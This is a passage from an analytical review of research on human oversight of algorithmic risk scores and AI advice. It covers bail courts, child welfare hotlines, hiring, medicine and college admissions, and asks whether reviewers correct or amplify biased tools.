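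Lobel argues that critics apply a double standard when they list an algorithm's failures without asking how often people fail at the same task. A proper comparison would cover each method's performance, how many people it can serve, how easily its decisions can be explained and its mistakes traced, how well it can improve, and who is liable. People do not always do better than algorithms, even on transparency. Judges can give reasons for their decisions, but Green and Chen's experiment suggests that they may not know what influenced them.

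The essay's best example is aviation, where pilots hand control to the autopilot when precision matters most. Planes may fly only a thousand feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is in control. However, an altimeter shows within seconds whether the autopilot is holding its height, and there is no comparable feedback on a bail tool's predictions about people in jail.

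Lobel's evidence on risk scores is thinner. Lobel writes that empirical evidence shows a reduction in overall racial bias when courts move to tools such as COMPAS. The Broward County figures cannot establish this, because they compare Black and white defendants under the tool, not decisions with and without it. Kleinberg and colleagues come closer to testing the claim, but they simulated a different algorithm. Lobel also cites a study by Amit Haim in which tools helped caseworkers investigate child abuse and reduced the risk of invasive investigations. That is encouraging, but the caseworkers still made the decisions, so the study supports assisting them more than replacing them.

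Although Lobel and Green reach different conclusions, both want tools compared with unaided officials, and both would act on the result. They differ on what to do before the result is known. Green would have humans decide alone, while Lobel objects to rules that treat AI as unlawful by default and asks policymakers to count the harm of leaving things as they are. A tool that has not been well compared with unaided officials does not meet Lobel's own condition for a duty to automate.

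### Prediction and moral judgement

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, doubt both the claim that machines decide better than people, which they call the "Awful Human Argument", and the claim that people decide better with machines than alone, which they call the "Better Together Argument". They accept that human decisions are often awful, but they argue that predicting and deciding are different activities, so beating judges at prediction does not show that an algorithm makes better decisions about people.

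In sentencing, a tool can estimate an offender's risk of committing another crime, but the estimate does not settle whether, or how much, that risk should affect the sentence. A six-year sentence cannot be factually correct in the way a guilty verdict can, because its length depends on what punishment is for. The risk is also not fixed, since prison, training and the opportunities available after release all affect it.

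A defender of automation could reply, in part, that legislators could decide openly how much risk should count and write that into a rule. The local formula behind the PSA's recommendations already works a little like this. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn against confusing a prediction with a decision, and note that judges may care about more than the outcome an algorithm predicts. Letting each judge weigh risk privately is not obviously more moral than debating its weight in public. But a rule cannot make exceptions that legislators failed to foresee, and Solove and Matsumi think some decisions need the compassion to make them.

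Critics of the tools also question whether consistency is always good. A biased tool applies its bias everywhere it is used, while a biased judge harms only the people in one courtroom and may not apply the bias every day. Similarly, a shared hiring tool can shut the same applicant out of every job that uses it. Meehl's followers are right to count human inconsistency as error, but some inconsistency can protect people when the consistent answer is prejudiced.

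Solove and Matsumi, following Green, see a tension between the algorithm's consistency and the human's flexibility, and they argue that combining the two does not resolve it. Letting officials override the score makes decisions less consistent, while limiting overrides makes them less flexible. Officials also face pressure to follow the score, because they have to justify departing from it but usually don't have to justify following it. Better working conditions of the kind the EDPS recommends could reduce that pressure, but officials would still need a way to decide which cases deserve an exception.

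Solove and Matsumi's criticism of easy solutions is more convincing than their guidance on what courts should do in practice. They say that nobody has produced a workable plan for combining people and machines, and that good decisions ultimately depend on good humans. That does little to help a defendant whose judge is prejudiced.

### Bias without the algorithm

Rejecting the algorithm may also leave much of the bias in place. Sandra Mayson, a law professor, argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that the deeper problem is prediction itself, because anyone who predicts has to use the past. If the police arrested Black people more often in the past, a forecast of arrests will rate Black people as riskier on average. This is true whether the forecast comes from software or from a judge's experience, but software makes the inequality visible by putting a number on it.

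Mayson distinguishes two sources of that inequality. The records may be distorted, as with label bias, or the predicted event may really occur at different rates across groups because poverty and segregation have affected them differently. Better data could help with distorted records but would not remove a real difference, and an accurate forecast would still carry the results of past injustice into future decisions. Mayson therefore doubts that removing inputs linked to race, or adjusting the outputs to make them equal, will solve the problem.

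Judges make predictions even without scores, and Mayson's argument is strong against anyone who overlooks this. It does not show that judges and algorithms reproduce the past to the same degree, so someone still has to compare them. It also applies only when an official must predict. A benefits agency can check people at random instead, so the argument is a better reason to keep a bail score than a fraud score.

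Mayson wants lawmakers to specify which risks matter, so that a court worried about violence does not rely on a forecast of arrest for any offense. She argues that a risk nobody can measure without racial distortion cannot justify coercion, and that would apply to a judge's intuition as much as to a score. Where courts can measure risk, she wants them to respond with support when possible. A defendant who seems likely to miss court could get a reminder or a lift instead of being jailed, and a mistaken forecast would then do little harm. This approach is harder to apply to a defendant who seems likely to kill someone, and in those cases Mayson's argument leaves the court with a forecast it has reason to distrust.

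## Do decision-makers follow biased scores?

Green's case for barring a tool assumes that reviewers do not reliably correct its errors, while the EDPS expects more of reviewers who have enough time, training and authority. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people advice with a known bias. In most of these experiments, the advice shifted people's decisions, and medical training offered little protection. The main contrary result comes from a real admissions office, where officers made nearly the same decisions whichever of two scores they saw.

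### Choosing whom to interview

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in 1,526 simulated hiring scenarios. In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two résumés belonged to white men and two to men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Names and memberships of student and ethnic associations signalled race, and a separate panel rated the four work histories about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so an attentive participant had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

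Participants made their first choice without advice. In the other scenarios they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI, though Wilson and colleagues had set the amount of bias. Neutral advice recommended one white and one non-white candidate. Moderately biased advice favoured either white or non-white candidates, about as strongly as three real language models had favoured white candidates in a test of résumé screening. Severely biased advice recommended either both white candidates or both non-white candidates.

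The table shows how often the advice favoured white candidates, and how often participants then picked more white candidates than non-white ones. The high-paid jobs included construction manager and nurse practitioner, and the low-paid jobs included housekeeper and usher.

| Advice | AI, high-paid jobs | Participants, high-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | Participants, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
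| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants chose the two sides at roughly equal rates when they had no advice or neutral advice. With moderately biased advice, their choices matched the AI's preference almost exactly, and with severely biased advice, their choices were only slightly less biased than the AI's. Some of the shifts under moderate bias were not statistically significant, but all the shifts under severe bias were. Participants followed the advice whichever side it favored, so selective adherence cannot fully explain their choices.

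Thinking badly of the advice did not stop people from following it. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-paid jobs when severely biased advice favoured non-white candidates. Participants who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched the usual stereotypes, but by 49 points when it ran against them. Perhaps they recognised only the familiar prejudice. In a University of Washington article, Wilson said that unless bias was obvious, people "were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". These subgroup figures come from an exploratory analysis, so they are less reliable than those in the table. Neither hiring experience nor a participant's score on a test of unconscious racial associations predicted how participants responded to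 the advice, although taking that test before the screening task may have made choices less stereotyped.

Whether this counts as over-reliance is debatable. Using an AI's recommendation to choose among four equally good candidates is not a mistake in any single case, and nothing in the résumés contradicted the AI. The bias shows up only across many choices, and each participant saw at most three sets of recommendations. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an AI's bias can persist despite human review, but it does not show that people would interview a clearly worse candidate because an AI recommended them.

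The participants were online workers paid a flat $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and no real applicant gained or lost an interview. They picked the unqualified candidate in about 15% of the original trials, which Wilson and colleagues dropped. A recruiter who has to answer to a hiring manager might examine the candidates more carefully. Participants chose evenly without advice, but the résumés signalled race so openly that they may have taken care to be fair. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier field study in which résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Their experiment therefore shows how biased advice affected people who otherwise chose evenly, and real recruiters may not choose evenly even without advice.

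### Clinicians and biased models

In medicine, the patient's file can contradict the model, so an experiment can detect over-reliance in the strict sense. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

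The clinicians worked on two cases alone and on six with a model's predictions. In three of those six, the model was deliberately biased. One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5). About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model used. The map could show that the model was relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density in an old patient. The biased model still lowered these clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points, and the small improvement over having no map could be due to chance.

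A biased prediction therefore lowered accuracy nearly four times as much as an ordinary one raised it. If both effects held in a real hospital, a model without heat maps would reduce accuracy overall once more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased.

These clinicians had the evidence in front of them and did better when they used it without the model, which is hard to call anything but over-reliance. Many may not have known what to look for, since AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of them were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. They also had only a few cases to learn how the model behaved, and they could not examine the patient again or order another test, as a doctor on a ward could.

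Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested racial and religious bias and whether the wording of the AI's advice mattered. They had 438 clinicians and 516 laypeople read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and choose between sending medical help and calling the police. They told participants to call the police only if the man might become violent. They randomly varied whether the summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it presented him as Muslim.

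One group decided without advice. The others saw advice from a language model, which was either unbiased or trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw the advice worded as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw only a note that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence.

Without advice, neither clinicians nor laypeople were more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. With biased instructions, the clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for Caucasian men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for others. At an odds ratio of 1.54, a 30% chance of a police call would rise to about 40%. The laypeople's ratios were 1.55 and 1.72, and clinical experience did not significantly reduce the effect. With biased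 flags, neither group showed a significant disparity.

Taken alone, the lack of a detected racial disparity with biased flags is weak evidence in their favour. The ratio for African-American men was 1.12 among clinicians who saw these flags, but the confidence interval reached 1.65, so the effect could be as large as the one from instructions. The direct effect of the advice is clearer evidence. A biased instruction to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82, while a biased flag had no detectable effect (0.87), and the two confidence intervals do not overlap.

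Flags seem to have protected people from bias mainly because they had little influence. Laypeople did not respond detectably to the unbiased flags either, so a format that guards against bad advice in this way also limits the benefit of good advice. Clinicians did follow the unbiased flags to some extent, with a ratio of 1.57, and Adam and colleagues suggest that they may have disregarded the biased model because it recommended the police unreasonably often. As in the hiring experiment, the baseline is also in doubt, because the summaries stated race outright. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler cue, such as a name or an accent, might have brought out prejudice that their participants did not show.

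### Corrections that miss the worst errors

People can change a tool's output often and still leave its worst mistakes in place. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Participants had nine facts about each pupil, such as favourite subject and family background, and earned more for accurate predictions. Each prediction started from a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person. The two kinds of recommendation never differed by more than two percentiles.

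The 184 participants who could adjust the recommendations did so 63% of the time, so they do not seem to have been rubber-stamping them. But they adjusted only 60% of the recommendations that were wrong by 26 percentiles or more, compared with 64% of the others. When they made a change, they also moved the bad recommendations by less (9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the others). Their final predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for another 108 participants who had to accept every recommendation unchanged.

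The difference between 60% and 64% is small, and it matters mostly because useful reviewers would have produced a large difference in the other direction. These reviewers couldn't do that because they saw the same nine facts as the model and got no feedback. On paper, a pupil who did far better than their profile suggests looks like any other pupil with that profile. In the earlier formula, *r* was fairly low because people did intervene, but *c* was low as well. Sele and Chugunova did find some automation bias, since participants who made a change adjusted the model's recommendations slightly less than they adjusted another person's. Yet when asked whether a human should always monitor algorithms that make important decisions, participants answered 75 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

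People catch some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Unlike a forecast, each figure could be checked against the table on the screen. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could find only by applying an accounting rule they had just learned. A wrong risk score is usually more like this last kind of error than like swapped digits.

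A week earlier, about 1,230 of these workers had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical half missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, but also rejected more correct figures. Attitude predicted performance better than demographic traits did. This is a correlation, so scepticism may not itself make people careful. Still, an office that asks its keenest AI users to review the figures could be choosing the people least likely to catch mistakes.

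Workers did about equally well whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers also made no meaningful difference, though 75 pence was a small incentive.

### A null result in college admissions

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in the admissions office of a selective US university, using 19,545 real applications from the 2022 admissions cycle. Universities had stopped requiring standardised test scores during the pandemic, and this one had introduced an algorithm to help its officers direct their attention. It used past decisions to estimate each applicant's chance of admission, which officers saw as a decile from 1 (the lowest tenth) to 10 (the highest).

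Lee and colleagues could not ethically show officers scores they knew to be too low, so they built two models with the same method and inputs, training one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, so neither was clearly the right one to use, but they put 73.2% of applicants in different deciles, with an average gap of about two deciles among those applicants. For each applicant, the officers saw a score from one model, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

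If officers followed the score, applicants should have got in more often when the draw gave them the higher of their two scores. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, about 4.4% got in when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points had a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps between the two scores did not produce consistently larger effects. Lee and colleagues also found no consistent effect among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, who had the best prospects and therefore the most to gain.

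This is strong evidence that people don't simply copy the score they see. The officers were professionals making real decisions, and the random draw rules out the possibility that applicants with higher scores were better.

The null result is less decisive than the size of the experiment suggests, however. The data rule out an average effect of more than about one percentage point, but only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would mean that seeing the higher score raised an applicant's chance by a quarter. The best estimate, 0.42 points, would raise it by about a tenth.

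The experiment also did not test a score biased against a group. Both models learned from the same university's decisions. If those decisions undervalued applicants from poor schools, both models would probably do so too, and switching between them could not show whether officers followed that shared bias. The two-year model did rate applicants from under-represented minorities about half a decile higher on average than the other model did. Among the 1,740 such applicants whose scores differed, showing officers the higher score raised the admission rate by an estimated 1.56 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.24. That estimate is not statistically significant, but it does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to those applicants.

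The university also never used the score as a threshold. If it had told officers to read only applications with a score of 6 or higher, the outcome for an applicant with a 5 from one model and a 7 from the other would have depended entirely on the draw. The officers' independence would not have helped applicants whose files they never read.

Finally, officers saw a score for every applicant, so the experiment cannot show what they would have decided without one. They may have given the scores little weight, or they may have given them considerable weight but treated a 6 and an 8 as much the same. In the second case, a larger, systematic error could still sway them. Lee and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

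### Why the results differ

Training alone evidently does not make people independent of a score, so expertise probably isn't enough to explain why admissions officers differed from the experimental participants, most of whom were not professionals. The clinicians in Jabbour's study followed a biased model on the kind of diagnosis they make at work. Lee and colleagues also cite research on felony sentencing in Virginia, where higher risk scores led judges to give longer sentences.

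Time does not fully explain the results either. Wilson and colleagues limited participants to about a minute for each qualified candidate to match real screening, but the admissions officers were also under pressure because applications had risen. In Beck's experiment, workers who spent longer missed fewer errors, after adjusting for other differences between them, but they also rejected more correct figures.

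The officers' other evidence probably mattered more. They read recommendation letters and counsellors' reports that neither model used, so they could have good reasons to admit or reject an applicant that were not reflected in the score. Sele and Chugunova's participants had no information beyond what the model used, and Wilson's résumés offered no reason to prefer one qualified candidate over another. Jabbour's clinicians do not fit this pattern, because they had a full file and still made errors. Perhaps the signs of respiratory failure are ambiguous enough that a prediction changes how a doctor interprets them. If so, the doctor's reading of the other evidence is not independent of the model.

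It was also easy for the officers to disagree with the score. An 8 was not an instruction to admit an applicant, and the university rejected nearly 95% of its applicants, so the officers must have turned down people with high scores every day. Someone told to call the police, however, has to reject that instruction to send medical help instead. Even a little extra work can make people disagree less often. When Beck and colleagues required workers who rejected a figure to type in the correct one, the workers rejected fewer figures. They let more errors through but also left more correct figures alone, so their overall accuracy did not fall.

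Prison officials in Catalonia work under very different conditions from the admissions officers. Their tool, RisCanvi, first estimates an inmate's risk of reoffending, and an official then confirms or changes the estimate. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials disagree with the tool 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

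As with VioGén, high agreement alone does not prove over-reliance. But the 18% figure is reason to question many of the high ratings, and Agudo and colleagues think the officials probably do not know it, because the system does not display it. They contrast this with an experiment in which people predicted reoffending themselves and seldom changed their answers after seeing a program's prediction and learning that the program was right 68% of the time.

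None of these studies varied expertise, time, evidence and the downsides of disagreeing with the tool together in one workplace, so any ranking of the four is partly guesswork. Judges in the Utah bail trial often overrode the tool even though they had little more than a short file and an explicit recommendation, which is a reason to be wary of simple theories about when people follow scores.

### Recruiters who feel in control

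For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 people who recruit staff in the United States and had used generative AI in hiring. Most were sure that they made the decisions themselves, but some described checking the AI's choices very little. One used an AI agent to screen résumés and said she could "almost blindly" pass on the 15% of candidates it approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible for the outcome and the bot did what she told it to do. Another saw no need to double-check which candidates her office's AI tool had filtered out, so an applicant it wrongly removed would be unlikely to get a second look.

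AI had also produced much of the material a recruiter might use to check a recommendation. It drafted job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and it summarised the interviews. One recruiter put these summaries in the candidate's file for the hiring manager, and said people very rarely went back to the transcript. A recruiter who checks an AI's ranking against an AI's summary may have little independent evidence, especially if both come from the same system. The admissions officers, by contrast, had letters and reports from outside the model.

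Many recruiters had not freely chosen to work this way. Some described company targets for using AI, and others worried about colleagues who filled jobs faster. Checking AI output takes time that employers expect the tools to save. Several recruiters had, however, become suspicious of applicants' polished, AI-written résumés and relied instead on "gut instinct" or a sense of who would fit the company's culture. Surati and colleagues point out that this can introduce the recruiters' own prejudices, so distrust does not necessarily make recruiters fairer.

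The interviews cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers contacted 560 people on LinkedIn to find 19 of their participants, looked only for people who already used AI, and relied on what those people remembered and chose to disclose. They did not test whether the tools were biased or whether a recruiter would have decided differently without them. But the gap between how these recruiters felt and how they worked fits the hiring experiment, in which people who dismissed the AI's advice still shifted towards it. An employer that wants to know whether its reviewers think for themselves would need to compare their decisions with and without the score, because it will learn little by asking them.

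## When people override a score, do they reduce bias or add to it?

A judge or recruiter who often overrides a tool is not just following its advice, but the overrides may be no fairer than the advice. An override can reflect a fact that the tool lacks, such as a caller's description of an injured child, or the decision-maker's own prejudice. It can also reflect a view about what should count in the decision. Lee and colleagues note that Virginia judges gave young defendants leniency despite their high risk scores. A judge could do that while fully believing the forecast. In all three cases, an agency's records would show the same mismatch between score and decision.

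To tell whether overrides reduce bias or add to it, researchers need something to compare them with. At a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, they found that workers corrected some of the tool's errors, and the resulting racial gap was smaller than the tool alone would have produced. In bail courts, most of the evidence suggests that overrides add to bias.

### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

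When someone calls the Allegheny County hotline about possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county began showing these workers a risk score from 1 to 20. One model estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home, another estimates the chance that the child will be reported again, and the worker sees the highest score from either model for any child in the case. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen also shows the label "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to send an investigator.

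After the launch, a technical fault caused the software to read some entries in the county's records as zero, so it displayed wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the score each worker saw with the score the model should have produced. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to show how workers responded to errors.

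Workers investigated families with the same displayed score more often when that score was too low, which suggests they were not simply following the screen. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low.

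Workers were less good at catching scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. They investigated 57% of families mistakenly given the mandatory label, compared with 66% of all families who had it. This is less reassuring than the other half of the result, because a tool that is biased against a group inflates its members' scores.

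A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the same model's corrected score, regardless of what happened to the child. The agency's decisions to open cases give some outside support for the workers' choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, but only 15% of the rest.

The fault was a factual error, and workers had ways to notice that something was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the correct entries in the county's data system. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, which De-Arteaga and colleagues think may have helped. Bias is harder to detect in a model that works as designed but was trained on biased records, because its inputs match the files. The study therefore shows that experienced staff can work around bad data, but not that they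 can recognise a biased forecast.

### The racial gap at the hotline

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues studied the same hotline with a different comparison. They took past reports in which workers had a choice and applied a rule of investigating every child with a high score and nobody else. The rule would have led to investigations of 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap was 9 points in the decisions of the workers, who saw the scores but could override them.

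After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculation in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The first two rows below show their revised figures. The third is calculated from their counts of children who qualified for the mandatory label.

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
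|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Rule: investigate all high scores | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Rule: investigate only "mandatory" cases | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

Comparing the first two rows is not quite fair to the tool, because the rule would have sent investigators to about 59% of these children and the workers chose about 47%. Part of the difference could come from where the researchers set the cut-off. The third row suggests that the cut-off is not the main explanation, since even a rule that selected far fewer children than the workers did would have left a wider gap than their decisions did. A cut-off that matched the workers' total would probably have done so too.

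A narrower gap isn't necessarily fairer. If Black children in the county faced greater danger on average, perhaps because of poverty, workers who evened out the rates might have missed some who needed help. Stapleton and colleagues tried to check this by measuring how often the rule and the workers were each right about the outcomes the tool predicts. The rule's accuracy differed by 13.6 points between Black and white children, and the workers' by 5.8.

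Overall accuracy was much less stable. In the original data, the rule was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%, but in the revised data the workers were more accurate, at 50.4% to the rule's 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think anyone can tell from these data which was more accurate. An investigation can itself lead to a child's removal, so the decision being studied can help produce the outcome used to judge it.

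The tool can also influence the worker. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to a score reduced racial disparity in investigations of low-risk children.

### Lenient recommendations in Kentucky

Before June 2011, Kentucky's bail judges could see a prediction of each defendant's risk but received no advice with it. The state then began recommending that judges not require cash bail from defendants with low or moderate predicted risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared how decisions changed for these defendants and for high-risk defendants, for whom the state made no such recommendation. Decisions without cash bail rose by about 50% in the low- and moderate-risk group. The new policy also required judges to consider predictions that some had been ignoring, so Albright estimated the effect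 of the recommendation separately. The recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off.

According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the median judge still overrode the lenient default in about two-thirds of cases. Pretrial release of low- and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63% to 67%, when full compliance would have released all of them. This small rise is compatible with Albright's much larger effect, because many defendants who get cash bail pay it and go home.

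Albright found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for others with the same algorithmic risk. Megan Stevenson, who first studied the reform, told The Intercept (2020) that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants but treated it as a warning sign for Black defendants.

A second cause of the gap is that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of Albright's work. A white defendant was therefore more likely to appear before a judge who followed the recommendations for everyone. Training judges to treat defendants alike would not close this part of the gap, since each judge might already be doing so.

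The recommendation was the same for Black and white defendants with equal scores, so the difference arose when judges used their discretion. Bias may not explain all of the difference, since two people with the same score can face different charges or have different histories, and judges may have responded to information in the file that the score left out.

### Testing selective adherence

An experiment can deal with this objection by changing only the person's ethnicity in the file. In three experiments in the Netherlands, each participant saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it.

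The first experiment tested 605 people for automation bias. Some were told that a prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not stick with the algorithm's prediction more often than the expert's, so the experiment found no special deference to machines. This is a demanding definition of automation bias, because it excludes people who follow both kinds of advice too readily, even though someone wrongly flagged would be no better off with them.

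The second experiment, with 904 people, repeated this test and got the same result. It also tested selective adherence by varying the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the prediction again made no significant difference, so the stereotype seems to have affected how people used advice in general.

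The participants in the third experiment were 1,345 civil servants who make such decisions for a living. It again found no automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. Besides the change in participants, the whole country had recently learned from the childcare benefits scandal what discriminatory risk scoring could do. The researchers suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but officials might have behaved the same way before the scandal, and the experiment cannot rule this out. If the scandal was responsible, the effect may fade as people forget it.

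Selective adherence is worse for the group that the tool already disfavours than accepting every score would be. As in the earlier example of unequal scrutiny, an official who clears false flags mostly for the favoured group can leave a wider gap between the groups than the tool produced. Time spent correcting mistakes about one group also leaves less time to correct mistakes about the other.

Overrides may still help the disfavoured group if officials clear even a few of its false flags. But this helps little when people compete for the same jobs, and not at all when overrides make decisions harsher. A Black defendant in Kentucky whose judge set cash bail against the tool's recommendation would have been better off with a judge who always followed it.

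Selective adherence is also harder to fix, because correcting the tool is not enough. Officials who selectively follow even an unbiased tool will make unequal decisions. The agency may not notice the problem, since a reasonable number of overrides looks like evidence that staff are using their own judgment.

### Bail judges compared with their algorithm

Kentucky's figures show who lost from the overrides, but not whether the judges were right about those defendants. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool scored defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing a court date and their risk of a new arrest, and recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and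 54% of its detention recommendations.

A judge who overrides the tool only because they release more people than other judges do is not misjudging anyone's risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83 out of 100 defendants, the researchers asked how the 83 with the lowest scores would have behaved if released. They defined misconduct as missing court or being arrested again, the only risks the law allowed the judges to consider.

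As in the New York bail study, the records do not show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this using the almost random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released nearly everyone with scores below a given level, so their records come close to showing how that whole group would behave. The researchers drew a line through the results for all the judges and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone.

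An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, compared with 6 for the 90% estimate.

New arrests partly reflect where police patrol, so counting them could make judges who corrected for that bias look mistaken. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, and when they considered white and non-white defendants separately.

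The 90% figure measures only accuracy. To measure racial bias, the researchers compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm when they overrode it. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy were more likely to beat it on fairness too, so a court may not have to sacrifice one to get the other.

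### What the better judges did differently

The 10% who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the tool used. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference to who was in this group. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, although this estimate is imprecise.

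The difference seems to come from how judges used information in the report that the tool ignored, such as the defendant's address, whether there was a telephone number, and any warning from a pretrial officer. The weaker judges were harder on people with no telephone or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing than the better judges to release people whose reports contained warning signs that did predict it.

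In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to set cash bail, while the weaker judges said they gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. At the same level of risk, the weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set cash bail. The better judges more often ordered drug or alcohol conditions, supervision or no contact with a victim.

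The weaker judges also reacted to unrelated cases. In the four shifts after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. Usually, a different judge had released the person. The drop was concentrated among defendants who resembled the stereotype of a violent offender, and the release rate of non-white defendants fell by 10 percentage points. An agency reviewing one of these overrides would attribute it to caution unless it noticed the timing.

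### Why the hotline and the courts differ

None of these studies compared a hotline with a courtroom, so any explanation of the difference is inference. The simplest explanation is that an override moves a decision towards what the official would have done without the tool. Overrides would then narrow a racial gap if the official's own gap was smaller than the tool's, and widen it if it was larger. In Allegheny County, workers had a gap of 7.8 points before the tool arrived, compared with 17.9 points for the rule based on high scores, so departures from the tool could easily narrow the gap. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges had larger gaps than the algorithm, and their overrides widened the gap.

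The information officials have probably matters too. Hotline workers heard the call and could search the records behind the score. The city's bail judges generally decided from the written report before speaking to the defendant, at hearings that usually lasted less than five minutes. But the better judges had the same reports and short hearings, so lack of information cannot be the whole explanation, and an official also has to know which details to ignore.

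Fear of blame may explain how judges respond to recommendations. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when the judge jails someone needlessly. Albright argues that Kentucky's recommendations worked partly because they protected judges from blame for lenient decisions. Public pressure can also push judges toward detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

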